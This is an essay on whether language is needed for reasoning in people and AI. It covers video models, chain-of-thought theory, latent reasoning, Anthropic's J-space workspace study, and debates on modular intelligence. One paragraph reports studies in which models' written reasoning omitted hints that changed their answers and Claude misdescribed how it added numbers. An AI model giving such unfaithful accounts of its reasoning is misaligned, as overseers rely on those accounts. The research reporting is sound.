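These experiments show that language can help with thinking without doing all of it. They don't rule out that text-trained systems could do the rest, and Tenenbaum acknowledges that people wrote at least part of the code for each of his most accurate models. His claim that language models generalise "only weakly and unpredictably" beyond their training data now looks too pessimistic for mathematics. His point that they generalise unevenly has held up better, since it fits the gap that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

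### Learners with little or no language

The success of language models can't show that language was necessary. Lupyan and colleagues say the most direct test would be to compare networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data. They expect the networks trained without language to struggle with tasks such as analogy.

Video generators come fairly close to such a test. *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 could solve many visual tasks it wasn't trained for, including mazes and symmetry puzzles, by generating a video in which the solution unfolds. However, people gave it instructions in words, and such systems learn from captioned videos. A language model also rewrote Veo 3's instructions and probably solved some of the puzzles itself.

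Newer video models can learn from examples as well as words. In *Video models are in-context learners*, Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) invented a rule for changing the colours of an image. Each pixel has red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. The new red value is 255 minus the old blue, green stays the same, and the new blue is the old red plus 128, minus 256 if the sum exceeds 255. A pixel of (200, 50, 30) becomes (225, 50, 72).

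When Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 received only a full description of the rule in words, it did no better than if it had left the image unchanged. A single example reduced its error in 31 of the 32 prompt arrangements that the researchers tested. The model got something from a picture that it couldn't get from an exact verbal description, which is good evidence that language isn't the only way to specify a new task. But the prompts with examples also included the description, and examples helped less consistently on reasoning tasks. On 50 visual reasoning tasks, five examples produced only a slight improvement, which may have been due to chance.

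Tests can underestimate or overestimate video models. *Visual prompt engineering for video models* (2026) reports that the models do better when researchers draw abstract puzzles as realistic scenes, so the abstract versions can underestimate them. Tests of video understanding can overestimate models by rewarding knowledge of language. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that a text-only model got 45.0% on a multiple-choice test about videos without seeing any of them, while two older models that did see the videos got 39.9% and 40.6%.

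*Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues, 2025) makes a fairer comparison between a video model with about five billion adjustable values and a language model with about four billion. The researchers left the original networks unchanged, added a small set of new adjustable values to each, and trained these on the same puzzles. The puzzles were grids, given to the video model as images and to the language model as text.

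One test was ARC-AGI, in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. With two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. The video model also needed fewer examples to learn Sudoku and mazes, sometimes only a tenth as many for mazes. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because its training text included a lot about chess.

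This counts against the idea that language is always the best preparation for abstract problems. But the video model's advantage may come from the format of the puzzles, since a maze is easier to follow as a picture than as a list of numbers. The video model had also learned from captioned videos, though its instructions in this experiment contained no information about the puzzles. Neither model was especially strong. OpenAI's o1-preview, a much larger language model, solved 21% of the ARC-AGI puzzles with one attempt, compared with 12.5% for the video model.

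Some puzzle-solving networks learn without any natural language. In *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau described a network with only seven million adjustable values that makes a guess and then repeatedly improves it. It solved about 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, more than many large language models of the time. A Sudoku version, trained on variations of 1,000 examples, solved about 87% of very hard puzzles.

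Abstract rule-finding therefore doesn't require language in machines, just as it doesn't in adults with severe aphasia. But the networks that do it without language are not open-ended. Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train a separate network for each type of puzzle, and the ARC-AGI network was trained on the examples from the test puzzles before answering. That network couldn't take on an unrelated task, such as planning a holiday.

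Researchers can use artificial data to test whether the format of language matters apart from its content. In 2022, Yuhuai Wu, Felix Li and Percy Liang first trained networks on the trivial task of copying a string of symbols without repeats, so that "a b a c b" became "a b c". When the networks later learned six practical tasks, such as summarising text, this training gave them about 65% of the benefit of first training on natural language. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025), Michael Hu and colleagues first trained a language model on strings of matching brackets. It then needed 33% less natural text to predict language as well as a model trained only on natural text.

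Brackets contain no facts about the world, so these benefits must come from practice with structure. This suggests that text teaches a network, among other things, a general ability to copy, match and keep track of symbols, which formal languages can also teach. The networks still had to learn from ordinary text or examples before they could do anything useful, so practice with structure alone doesn't replace human writing.

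### Code, images and rewards

Today's leading models aren't trained only on natural language either, since their training data include a great deal of program code and usually images. Code counts as language in the broad sense that Arkoudas and Batzoglou prefer, but not in the narrow sense that Fedorenko and colleagues use. The same is true of Lean, so even the Riemann proof is only partly a success for natural language.

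Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the attempts, so the model learns things that nobody has written down. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this training had raised a model's score on the AIME from about 16% to over 70%. The model had already finished learning from text, so text alone can't explain the improvement. Reinforcement learning works best when answers are easy to check, which probably explains much of why models do better on tasks with checkable answers than on others.

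But reinforcement learning depends on the model succeeding occasionally. Suppose a correct proof is 200 characters long, in a notation with 50 symbols. A model choosing symbols at random would produce it with a probability of about 10⁻³⁴⁰, so it would almost certainly never get a success to learn from. If training on text raises the probability to 1%, the model will succeed about once in every hundred attempts. Training on text may therefore make reinforcement learning practical on such a wide range of problems, even when reinforcement learning accounts for most of the final skill. Games are an exception, because a beginner playing against itself wins about half the time. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess, shogi and Go this way without any text, though it needed separate training for each game.

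### From machines back to people

A machine can reach the same result as a person in a different way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls AI a form of "alien intelligence" in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), and recommends testing it with methods psychologists use on babies and animals. She cites as a warning Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. He tapped out correct answers with his hoof, but he was watching for small movements people made when he reached the right number.

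Language models are also trained on far more text than any person could read. Mahowald and colleagues describe a competition for models trained on at most 100 million words, roughly as many as a child might hear by age ten. The best models learned English grammar well. This suggests that a child hears enough language to learn grammar, but not that a child could learn to reason from that much language alone.

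Children also have much besides language. As The Straits Times' *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) notes, people in debates about AI often cite the deaf and blind writer Helen Keller as evidence of what language can do for a mind. But Keller could see and hear until she was 19 months old, and afterwards she could still touch, smell and move around. She could connect words to things she had experienced, and she also had the core knowledge that infants seem to start with.

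A language model starts with none of this, so training on text has to build the ability to use knowledge as well as supply the knowledge itself. This shows that text contains enough information for a learner to acquire general skills as well as facts, which makes it more plausible that learning a language also changes how children think. Only research on children can settle whether they learn those skills from language or already have them when they start to talk.

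## Do language models reason in words?

Language models acquire much of their skill from text, but a system can learn from text without reasoning in words, just as people can still calculate after losing their grammar. Models do visibly use words when they write out a chain of thought. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave the language model PaLM a few worked solutions to imitate, so that it wrote out its steps, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from about 18% to 57%. Whether the words themselves matter depends on why the steps help and on what happens inside the network between one written word and the next.

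### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a fixed stack of layers, each of which adds information from earlier tokens. A model with 80 layers therefore goes through 80 stages of work before producing the next token, however hard the question is. It can do many calculations at once within a stage, but a calculation that depends on another's result must wait for a later stage.

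Some problems need more stages as they get longer. Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and then shuffles the cups 1,000 times. Following the shuffles one by one to find the ball takes 1,000 stages. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, takes only about ten. But a million shuffles would take about 20 stages even with merging, and a model with a fixed number of layers will eventually have too few as the number of shuffles grows.

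Writing removes this limit. Each token the model writes goes in at the bottom of the stack, and the layers run again. If the model writes down the ball's position after every shuffle, each pass has to track only one shuffle. An 80-layer model that writes 500 tokens can carry out up to 40,000 stages in sequence.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal made this precise in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) by analyzing how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write for an input of length *n*. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the transformer gains little. If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can solve any problem that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible situations, such as the positions of five cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, the transformer can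 solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that also grows as a fixed power of *n*. In their proof, the transformer imitates Turing's clerk, writing one token for each of the clerk's steps.

Their result assumes slightly idealised versions of two transformer components and numerical precision that increases slowly with input length. The claim that transformers can't follow the cups without writing steps also depends on a conjecture about parallel computation that is widely believed but unproved.

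Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu, Denny Zhou and Tengyu Ma avoided that conjecture in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) by studying a weaker transformer, whose numbers have the same limited precision however long the input is. It can't tell whether a long string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s unless it writes out intermediate steps. For 1101, it can write "odd, even, even, odd", updating its answer after each digit, so the last word is the answer for the whole string. More generally, with *T* steps it can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* simple logic gates can solve, because it can write down the output of one gate at a time. The lists of numbers inside the transformer have to get slightly longer as the input does.

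These theorems show that suitable settings of a transformer's adjustable values exist, but not that training will find them. They also concern problems that grow without limit, so a large model may still solve a short problem in one pass. The proofs don't require the steps to be words, since any small set of distinct symbols would do.

### Joining facts that never appeared together

Extra computing power can't be the whole explanation, because written steps also help with questions that need very little calculation. In *Why think step by step?* (2023), Ben Prystawski, Michael Li and Noah Goodman trace this benefit to the way people and models learn about things in small clusters. Two facts may never appear together, even though a third fact connects them.

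Suppose heavy rain in the hills (A) tends to make a river high (B), and a high river tends to stop the ferry (C). A model has read weather reports that mention the rain and the river, and ferry notices that mention the river and the ferry, but nothing that mentions the rain and the ferry together. From the reports it has learned that the river is high on 80% of days with heavy rain. From the notices it has learned that the ferry stops on 90% of days when the river is high and 20% of days when it isn't. If rain affects the ferry only through the river, then:

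P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + P(not B|A) × P(C|not B)
= 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2
= 0.76

A model that answers immediately has no data linking rain to ferries, so its best guess is how often the ferry stops on any day. If the river is high on 30% of all days, that is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. A model that first writes whether the river is high can use what it learned from both sources. Each chain of thought will include either a high river or a low one, but over many attempts, 76% will conclude that the ferry stops.

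Prystawski and colleagues proved that an idealised learner behaves this way when the variables form a simple chain. They then trained small transformers on artificial worlds of 100 linked yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed only a few variables that were close together in the network, and some related pairs never appeared in the same sample. When asked about those pairs, the models gave more accurate estimates if they first generated values for the variables in between. Generating irrelevant variables didn't help, and neither did intermediate steps when the training samples ignored the links between variables. Models that learned from small local samples and used intermediate steps also needed much less data than models that saw all the variables at once.

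Spelke and Carruthers thought language did something similar for people by joining pieces of knowledge that would otherwise stay separate. But the transformers wrote only the names and values of variables, with almost no grammar. A step common to both bodies of knowledge connected them.

### Which problems gain

If written steps help mainly with long calculations and indirect connections, they should help much less with other tasks. Zayne Sprague and colleagues found this pattern when they reviewed more than 100 papers and tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions (*To CoT or not to CoT?*, 2024). Writing steps helped a great deal with mathematics and formal logic but only slightly with most other subjects. On a broad test of knowledge, almost all the benefit came from items with an equals sign in the question or the answer.

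Writing out steps can even make models less accurate. Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks that people do worse at when they put their thinking into words, such as recognising faces and picking up the hidden pattern in a set of letter strings. On the letter strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, which wrote out its reasoning, was as much as 36 percentage points less accurate than GPT-4o answering directly. These were different models, so the steps may not explain the whole gap. Both studies tested models that are now old, but the theory gives a reason to expect the general pattern to last, because more passes add little when a network can solve a problem in one.

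The content of the steps matters as well as their number. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) compared 192,000 pieces of reasoning by 18 models with 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. Models most often started building a solution before working out what the problem was. The researchers then told models to follow the order of steps typical of successful reasoning. For a dilemma, this meant identifying the conflicting values, listing ways to resolve the conflict and tracing the consequences of each. The strongest models' accuracy rose by 18.8 percentage points on dilemmas and 9.7 points on loosely defined problems in general, but weaker models got worse.

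A written chain of thought does not always record how the model reached its answer. Li and colleagues found that people's reasoning tends to become incoherent when it goes wrong, whereas models' failed reasoning still reads well. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of its chains of thought, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Another Anthropic team examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal components estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

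### Must the steps be words?

Even meaningless symbols can help a little. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman trained small transformers to write a row of dots before answering. The transformers could then solve problems that they couldn't solve when answering immediately, such as checking whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The dots let them do more calculations in parallel. But a dot looks the same whatever the network has just worked out, so it can't carry a result into the next pass, and dots don't help with following 1,000 shuffles.

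Another method keeps the intermediate results of a model's reasoning without putting them into words. At the end of each pass, a model has a list of numbers from which it chooses its next token, and choosing discards most of the information in the list. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so each choice can carry at most 16 bits, while the smallest version's list contains 768 numbers. In December 2024, Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", which feeds the whole list back into the model instead of a token.

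They tested it with GPT-2 on school mathematics and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories. In ProsQA, the model reads statements such as "every yumpus is a rompus" and has to find a chain of them that leads to the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | School mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answering immediately | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Writing steps in words | 42.9 | 77.5 |
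| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without gradual training | 14.4 | 76.1 |

Reasoning in words worked better for the mathematics, and reasoning in internal states worked better for the puzzles. Hao and colleagues think this is because a written step commits the model to one path, whereas an internal state can represent several paths at once, which helps with the many dead ends in ProsQA.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to the role of language. The researchers trained Coconut on solutions written in words, then replaced the written steps with internal states a few at a time. Without this gradual training, Coconut did no better than a model that answered immediately. GPT-2 could reason without words, but only after learning from reasoning in words. This resembles the developmental version of the claim about people, although other training methods might not need the written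 solutions.

One alternative is to repeat some of the layers. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can run the same block of layers many times before producing each token. More repetitions improved its answers on reasoning tests, and the training data didn't need to include worked steps. The tiny puzzle-solving network described earlier also revises its guesses repeatedly without writing any text.

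Sequential reasoning therefore doesn't have to take place in words. But these models were built to work without words. An ordinary language model also does some reasoning that it doesn't write out, in the layers between one token and the next. Researchers have to examine the model's internal computations to find out what form that reasoning takes.

### A workspace inside Claude

Anthropic's study of this silent reasoning, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, July 2026), starts from global workspace theory. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the theory in the 1980s to explain why people are aware of only a little of what their brains do. According to the theory, many specialised systems work in parallel and mostly in isolation. When a piece of information enters a small shared workspace, the brain broadcasts it to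 all of them, and the person can then report it, keep it in mind and reason with it. Carruthers gave this role to sentences, but global workspace theory doesn't require the workspace's contents to be linguistic.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude by searching for information that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

1. Take the list of numbers, *h*, that represents the model's state at one token, partway up the stack of layers.
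2. Calculate how a tiny change in each number would alter the model's final state, at that token and at later ones.
3. Average the results over about 1,000 varied texts to get a table of numbers, *J*.
4. Multiply *h* by *J*, then apply the model's usual method for turning a final state into a score for every token.

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. Averaging picks out tokens the model is ready to produce in many contexts, rather than those it is about to produce in one. The method gives each token its own pattern of activity. The researchers use the term "J-space" for activity made up of a small number of these patterns, usually no more than 25.

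For example, they gave Claude the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a similar result with Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model that anyone can download. "Spiders" ranked highest from layer 22 to layer 24 of 34, and words such as "legs" then ranked highest.

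Finding a word's pattern in the model's state doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Gurnee and colleagues also edited the patterns. To replace France with China, they measured how strongly each country's pattern was present and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. They made the same edit for every question about France, and Claude then gave the capital as Beijing, the language as Chinese and the continent as Asia. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude's answer for the number of legs from eight to six.

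But the edit often failed. The researchers tried 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers, and Claude gave the answer that fitted the new word in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the edit's strength raised the number of successes to 101. Swaps between countries worked best and swaps between numbers worst. On questions like the one about spiders, which require an unstated intermediate step, swaps succeeded 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

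The researchers tested whether the word-linked patterns are just one of many places where Claude stores the same idea. They found each intermediate idea by a method that didn't use the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation in the activity, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time. Swapping the outside part changed the answer 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers stopped it from affecting the J-space.

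### What Claude lost and kept

The researchers then removed the ten most active word-linked patterns at every token, across a range of layers. They kept the patterns for any word the model was about to say. The table shows how Sonnet 4.5 performed after the heaviest removal. A large loss means it scored well below Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

| Little or no loss | Large loss |
|---|---|
| Answering multiple-choice questions | Answering questions that need an unstated step |
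| Finding the odd one out | Completing analogies |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising a passage |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Translating |
| Judging whether a text is positive or negative | Writing sonnets |
| | Decoding a simple cipher |
| | Answering trivia questions |

Accuracy on the questions with an unstated step dropped almost to zero. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This suggests that writing and the J-space can both hold intermediate results until the model uses them.

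Another experiment distinguished between using a language and thinking about it. Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

Claude can also count without number words. It can continue a text whose lines are all about the same length and break each new line in roughly the right place, which requires tracking the number of characters. While it did this, the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and replacing those in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where Claude broke the lines.

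Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive removal of the J-space as automatic and the others as flexible, but the distinction isn't clear-cut. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space, yet removing it made the model worse at answering trivia questions. The researchers also say they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space. If "automatic" just means "survives the removal", the finding that automatic tasks survive is true by definition.

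### Words are not sentences

Patterns chosen for their connection to speech also carry Claude's silent reasoning, which the method did not guarantee. This does not show that Claude thinks in words, because the lens labels every pattern it finds with a token and could hardly have found anything else.

Even so, the lens displays only a list of words. If it displays "dog", "bites" and "man", a reader can't tell who bit whom. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the model may combine its concepts into relations or give them roles, but their lens can't detect this. The study therefore provides no evidence that Claude's silent thoughts have the compositional structure that Carruthers and Fodor, in their different ways, thought essential.

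The removal experiment makes it even less likely that Claude reasons in inner sentences. Without its most active word-linked patterns, Claude could still write grammatically and judge other people's grammar, but it couldn't connect two facts. The two men with severe aphasia had the opposite problem, since they could discover abstract rules but couldn't tell who splashed whom. In both cases, either the ability to build sentences or the ability to reason was impaired while the other remained.

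The patterns may represent concepts more than the words that name them. When the researchers asked Claude in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the lens showed the word for "big" in both English and Chinese. Replacing the English patterns for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models, was one of the outside experts Anthropic invited to comment on the study before publication. He suggests a reason why concepts might be tied to words. Many parts of a network need to use the same idea, such as "basketball", so they need a shared pattern for it. Almost any pattern would work, but the one that leads to saying "basketball" is an obvious candidate because training already pushes many parts of the network towards it.

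Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study the possibility of consciousness in AI, think that if Claude has a true workspace, the J-space only approximates it (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The vocabulary has separate tokens for "dog", "Dog" and "DOG", which mean the same thing, but it may have none for "sheepdog". A true workspace might have one pattern for each concept, and perhaps different patterns for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which would be a step towards sentence structure.

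Butlin and his colleagues accept that Claude has a set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single stream, in which the current contents influence what enters next. They see no clear evidence for a workspace in the full sense, because in the theory a workspace connects separate modules, and nobody has shown that Claude has any. They add that the patterns' wide influence may partly reflect how the researchers found them, since a search for patterns that affect later words will favour influential ones.

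Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of the theory, are more impressed and call the study a landmark in consciousness research. They see a possible link to Dehaene's proposal that people think in several inner languages. Activity in the J-space tends to be concentrated in a few strong patterns, as one would expect if the network were using continuous numbers to imitate separate symbols. They also question the J-space's capacity, because about 25 patterns are active at once, whereas people can hold only three or four items in working memory. But many of the 25 are related. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at any time, and any single layer held one or two.

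### Does it hold up in other models?

Nanda and his students repeated parts of the study with Qwen 3.6 27B, a Chinese model that anyone can download. He considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. The experiments with several languages succeeded, but those on planning rhymes and doing arithmetic failed, and replacing a pattern had a weak effect on what the model reported thinking of.

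Nanda's results on unstated intermediate steps were inconclusive. If a model works out "France" before answering "Paris", editing "France" should have an effect that editing "Paris" can't explain. In Qwen, editing the answer always worked at least as well as editing the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and that the patterns for a country and its capital are so similar that changing one partly changes the other. Gurnee and colleagues had ruled out such overlap for Claude by showing that edits to the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network than edits to the answer.

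The experiments that failed or gave unclear results in Qwen were mostly those that tested silent reasoning. Nanda thinks mistakes in his team's quick replication, or Qwen's weaker abilities, may explain these results. Until someone repeats those experiments successfully on another model, the evidence that word-linked patterns carry multi-step reasoning comes almost entirely from Claude.

The lens's results also depend heavily on the model's vocabulary. Some Chinese phrases are single tokens in Qwen, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda's team found that this phrase and three similar ones became active when Qwen read puns, lines of poetry and other text whose purpose was unclear. When the team suppressed them, Qwen was less likely to recognise a pun. An English vocabulary has no single token for such a phrase, so the lens would miss the same process in a model with that vocabulary.

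Other researchers have tried to use the J-space. *J-CoT* (2026) describes a method that resembles Coconut but passes word-linked patterns from one step to the next. With this method, a version of Qwen with eight billion adjustable values averaged 53.9% on two mathematics tests, a programming test and ProsQA. The average was 50.9% when the model developed its own internal format instead, and 49.5% when it couldn't read its earlier patterns back. Word-linked patterns therefore seem to be a good format for a language model's silent steps, though a gap of three points doesn't suggest that they are necessary.

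Words may be a good format for a language model's intermediate results only because the model's output is text. Gurnee and colleagues point out that such a model can act only by producing tokens, so it is efficient to keep intermediate results in a form close to tokens. People also act with their bodies, and their conscious thoughts include images and planned movements as well as words. The researchers predict that language models that also generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace. If so, the words in Claude's J-space reflect the kind of output it produces, not a general need for language in flexible reasoning.

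## If language makes humans general, could specialised AI parts become general the same way?

Claude's word-linked patterns belong to one network, and training shaped its parts together. Engineers can also build an AI system from separately made programs, such as one that recognises images, one that proves theorems and one that plans routes. If language turned specialised human abilities into an open-ended mind, a common language might do the same for such programs. But the same idea about humans can also lead to the opposite conclusion.

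### Two arguments from one idea

The hopeful version, which can go by the name of the assembly argument, runs as follows:

1. The human brain consists largely of specialised systems.
2. No single one of these systems could handle the range of problems that people solve.
3. Language gives the systems a shared symbolic medium in which they can pool their results.
4. This pooling makes people open-ended.
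5. Specialised AI parts could pool their results in the same way.
6. Therefore, specialised AI parts with a shared symbolic medium could become open-ended.

Carruthers's proposal that sentences combine the outputs of modules is one version of premise 3. The sceptical version is the general-tools argument:

1. People are open-ended because they have general tools, such as language, logic, mathematics and writing, and know how to use them.
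2. Specialised systems without such tools do not become open-ended, however many of them there are.
3. A collection of narrow AI parts has no such tools unless someone builds them.
4. Therefore, a collection of narrow parts will not become open-ended just by growing.

The premises of this argument don't establish whether the general tools are harder to build than the specialised parts. People who find the argument convincing usually add that they are, but the tools might turn out to be easier.

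The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, since both imply that the parts need a general medium. In the assembly argument, the medium is just a standard way to connect the parts, which supply the intelligence, whereas in the general-tools argument, much of the intelligence lies in making and using the medium.

### What a shared language saves

Suppose an AI system has ten parts that each store results in a different format. If every part may need results from every other, engineers have to build a link for each pair. With *n* parts, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten parts need 45 links. If the parts can all read and write one shared language, ten links are enough, one for each part.

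| Parts | Links between pairs | Links to a shared language |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100 |

The shared language also makes the system easier to extend, because an eleventh part would need only one new link instead of ten.

Machine translation has the same structure, since ten languages make 45 pairs. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a 2016 Google system that handled many pairs with one model, apparently through an internal representation of meaning that belonged to no particular language. A shared medium can therefore reduce the number of links needed without being a natural language.

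But each message now goes through two translations, and whatever the shared language can't express is lost. A witness may remember a face perfectly and still describe it poorly to a police artist. The video model that learned more about a colour rule from one example than from a full verbal description had a similar problem.

### What it leaves unsolved

Suppose a museum asks a ten-part system why one of its paintings is cracking. The parts include an image analyser, a chemistry program and a program that logs the temperature and humidity of each room, and all ten can read and write English.

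Translating results into English may be harder than the link count suggests. The climate program takes a reading every minute, or 525,600 a year, and countless true sentences could describe that record. The useful one might be "The air becomes very dry every Monday night." To select it, the program needs information about what the museum is trying to find out, which a thermometer and a logbook can't provide.

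The system also has to break the question into smaller ones. If an investigation takes five steps and any of the ten parts could carry out each step, there are 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences of parts, and the system still has to decide what to ask each part. The image analyser could use English to send the climate program a question about Monday nights, but being able to use English doesn't supply the question. Turing's clerk could likewise follow any procedure, but someone else had to choose it.

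Finally, none of the parts may be able to handle the cause, such as vibration from a new tram line. The system can state in English that someone should measure the vibration. It then has to obtain or train a new part, which requires data and a way to check whether the part works.

### Stitching narrow programs together

Brian Tomasik's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, written mostly in the mid-2010s, comes closest to the assembly argument. As a computer science student, Tomasik dismissed AI programs as "just a bunch of hacks". He changed his mind because of cognitive science, since the brain's own algorithms can look just as dumb up close. He came to think that brains and narrow AI differ only in degree, and that broad AI could emerge from narrow AI if people stitched the parts together in the right ways.

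Tomasik also thinks that stitching abilities together is the hard part. An agent has to work out which ability to use in each situation to pursue a larger goal, and he doubted that scaling up existing methods could overcome this difficulty. So he accepts something like the conclusion of the assembly argument and the main warning of the general-tools argument, which are consistent if the stitching is difficult but possible.

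Tomasik doesn't propose language as the thread connecting specialised parts. Drawing on Dennett, he notes that our ancestors' brains had grown to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's before language, cooking and farming appeared, and he infers that most of the later rise in human ability came from culture. He also considers Chomsky's view that language depends on inborn machinery. If Chomsky is right, some of what looks like general intelligence is finely tuned, special-purpose software that engineers would need a long time to reproduce. Language models have since learned grammar without built-in machinery for it, so Chomsky's view is no longer much of a reason to expect slow progress in AI.

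Tomasik's comments on copied brains illustrate how hard it could be to connect parts that lack a common medium. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that digital copies of human brains might be split into modules that could then be connected to one another. Tomasik finds this implausible because a vast number of signals would have to be routed to the right places, which differ from one brain to the next. He thinks building something new would be much easier.

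The essay also discusses the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that no number of chimpanzees, however well organised, could learn to write. Readers objected that no neuron can learn to write either, yet some brains made of neurons can. Alexander replied that evolution had organised the neurons, and that the organiser is mainly responsible for the result. Tomasik answers that companies also improve their organisation by trial and error, and that chimpanzees are unusually hard to combine, whereas software is easier. Alexander's point still matters for AI parts, because if he is right, what a collection can do depends more on its organiser than on how many parts it has.

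### Many modules or a few insights?

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued since 2008 about whether one AI project could suddenly leave the rest of the world behind. Much of their dispute is about whether intelligence has a core. Hanson, whom Tomasik quotes, thinks "intelligence" is just a name for doing many mental tasks well using many good modules, so there is no one place to improve it. To become much better at learning, a project would have to improve at hundreds of kinds of learning. Hanson also says he never saw one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another in his nine years as an AI researcher.

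Yudkowsky replied in 2016 by citing two DeepMind systems. One learned to play dozens of Atari video games from pixels, without being adjusted for each one. The other, AlphaGo, beat a top Go player and needed little of the detailed work that had gone into earlier Go programs. He argued that DeepMind didn't have to trade modules with anyone, because one design insight had let it get ahead of its competitors.

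Tomasik grants that a new general tool can make many specialised ones obsolete at once, but he thinks Atari games and Go are too easy as examples. Few people had tried hard to write programs for most of the Atari games. DeepMind's player scored nothing on *Montezuma's Revenge* and below human level on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which Microsoft researchers later beat with a system built for that game alone. Go takes place in a tiny world with simple rules. He expected AI systems to keep relying on outside services, such as web search, for real problems.

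Language models have since provided some support for both views. One kind of network replaced separate programs for translating, summarising and answering questions, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But it learned these tasks from text written by millions of people, which fits Hanson's view that ability comes from accumulating a lot of detail.

Richard Ngo, then a student of AI, gave a different reason for believing in a core. His 2018 essay *A model of intelligence*, which he calls very speculative, starts from Wallace's puzzle of why people are good at tasks their ancestors never faced. Ngo argues that if human intelligence combined many small abilities, other animals should have most of them, and some species should be half as good as people at learning language or a quarter as good at building tools. No species is, so he thinks a few core abilities probably account for the difference.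 He guesses that they are compositionality, abstraction and imagination.

Compositionality lets people who have just learned the invented verb "to dax" understand "If I hadn't daxed as often, you'd be happier." Abstraction lets people treat a huge number of cells as one person, which matters because they can hold only a few items in mind at a time. Imagination reverses abstraction by going from a concept to examples. The words "snakes on a trampoline" make most people picture what might happen next. Ngo thinks people differ least from other animals in imagination.

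His inference assumes that small abilities add up, but a failure in any one of them may make the whole task fail. Suppose learning a language takes ten abilities, and an animal's version of each works 70% of the time. The animal will succeed in only 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of its attempts. At 95% for each ability, the figure is about 60%. Modest improvements in many small abilities could therefore look like something new. Animals also have more of these abilities than his argument suggests, since crows can compare relations and bonobos seem to combine calls. Humans do solve a more open-ended range of problems than animals, but that doesn't show how many abilities account for the difference.

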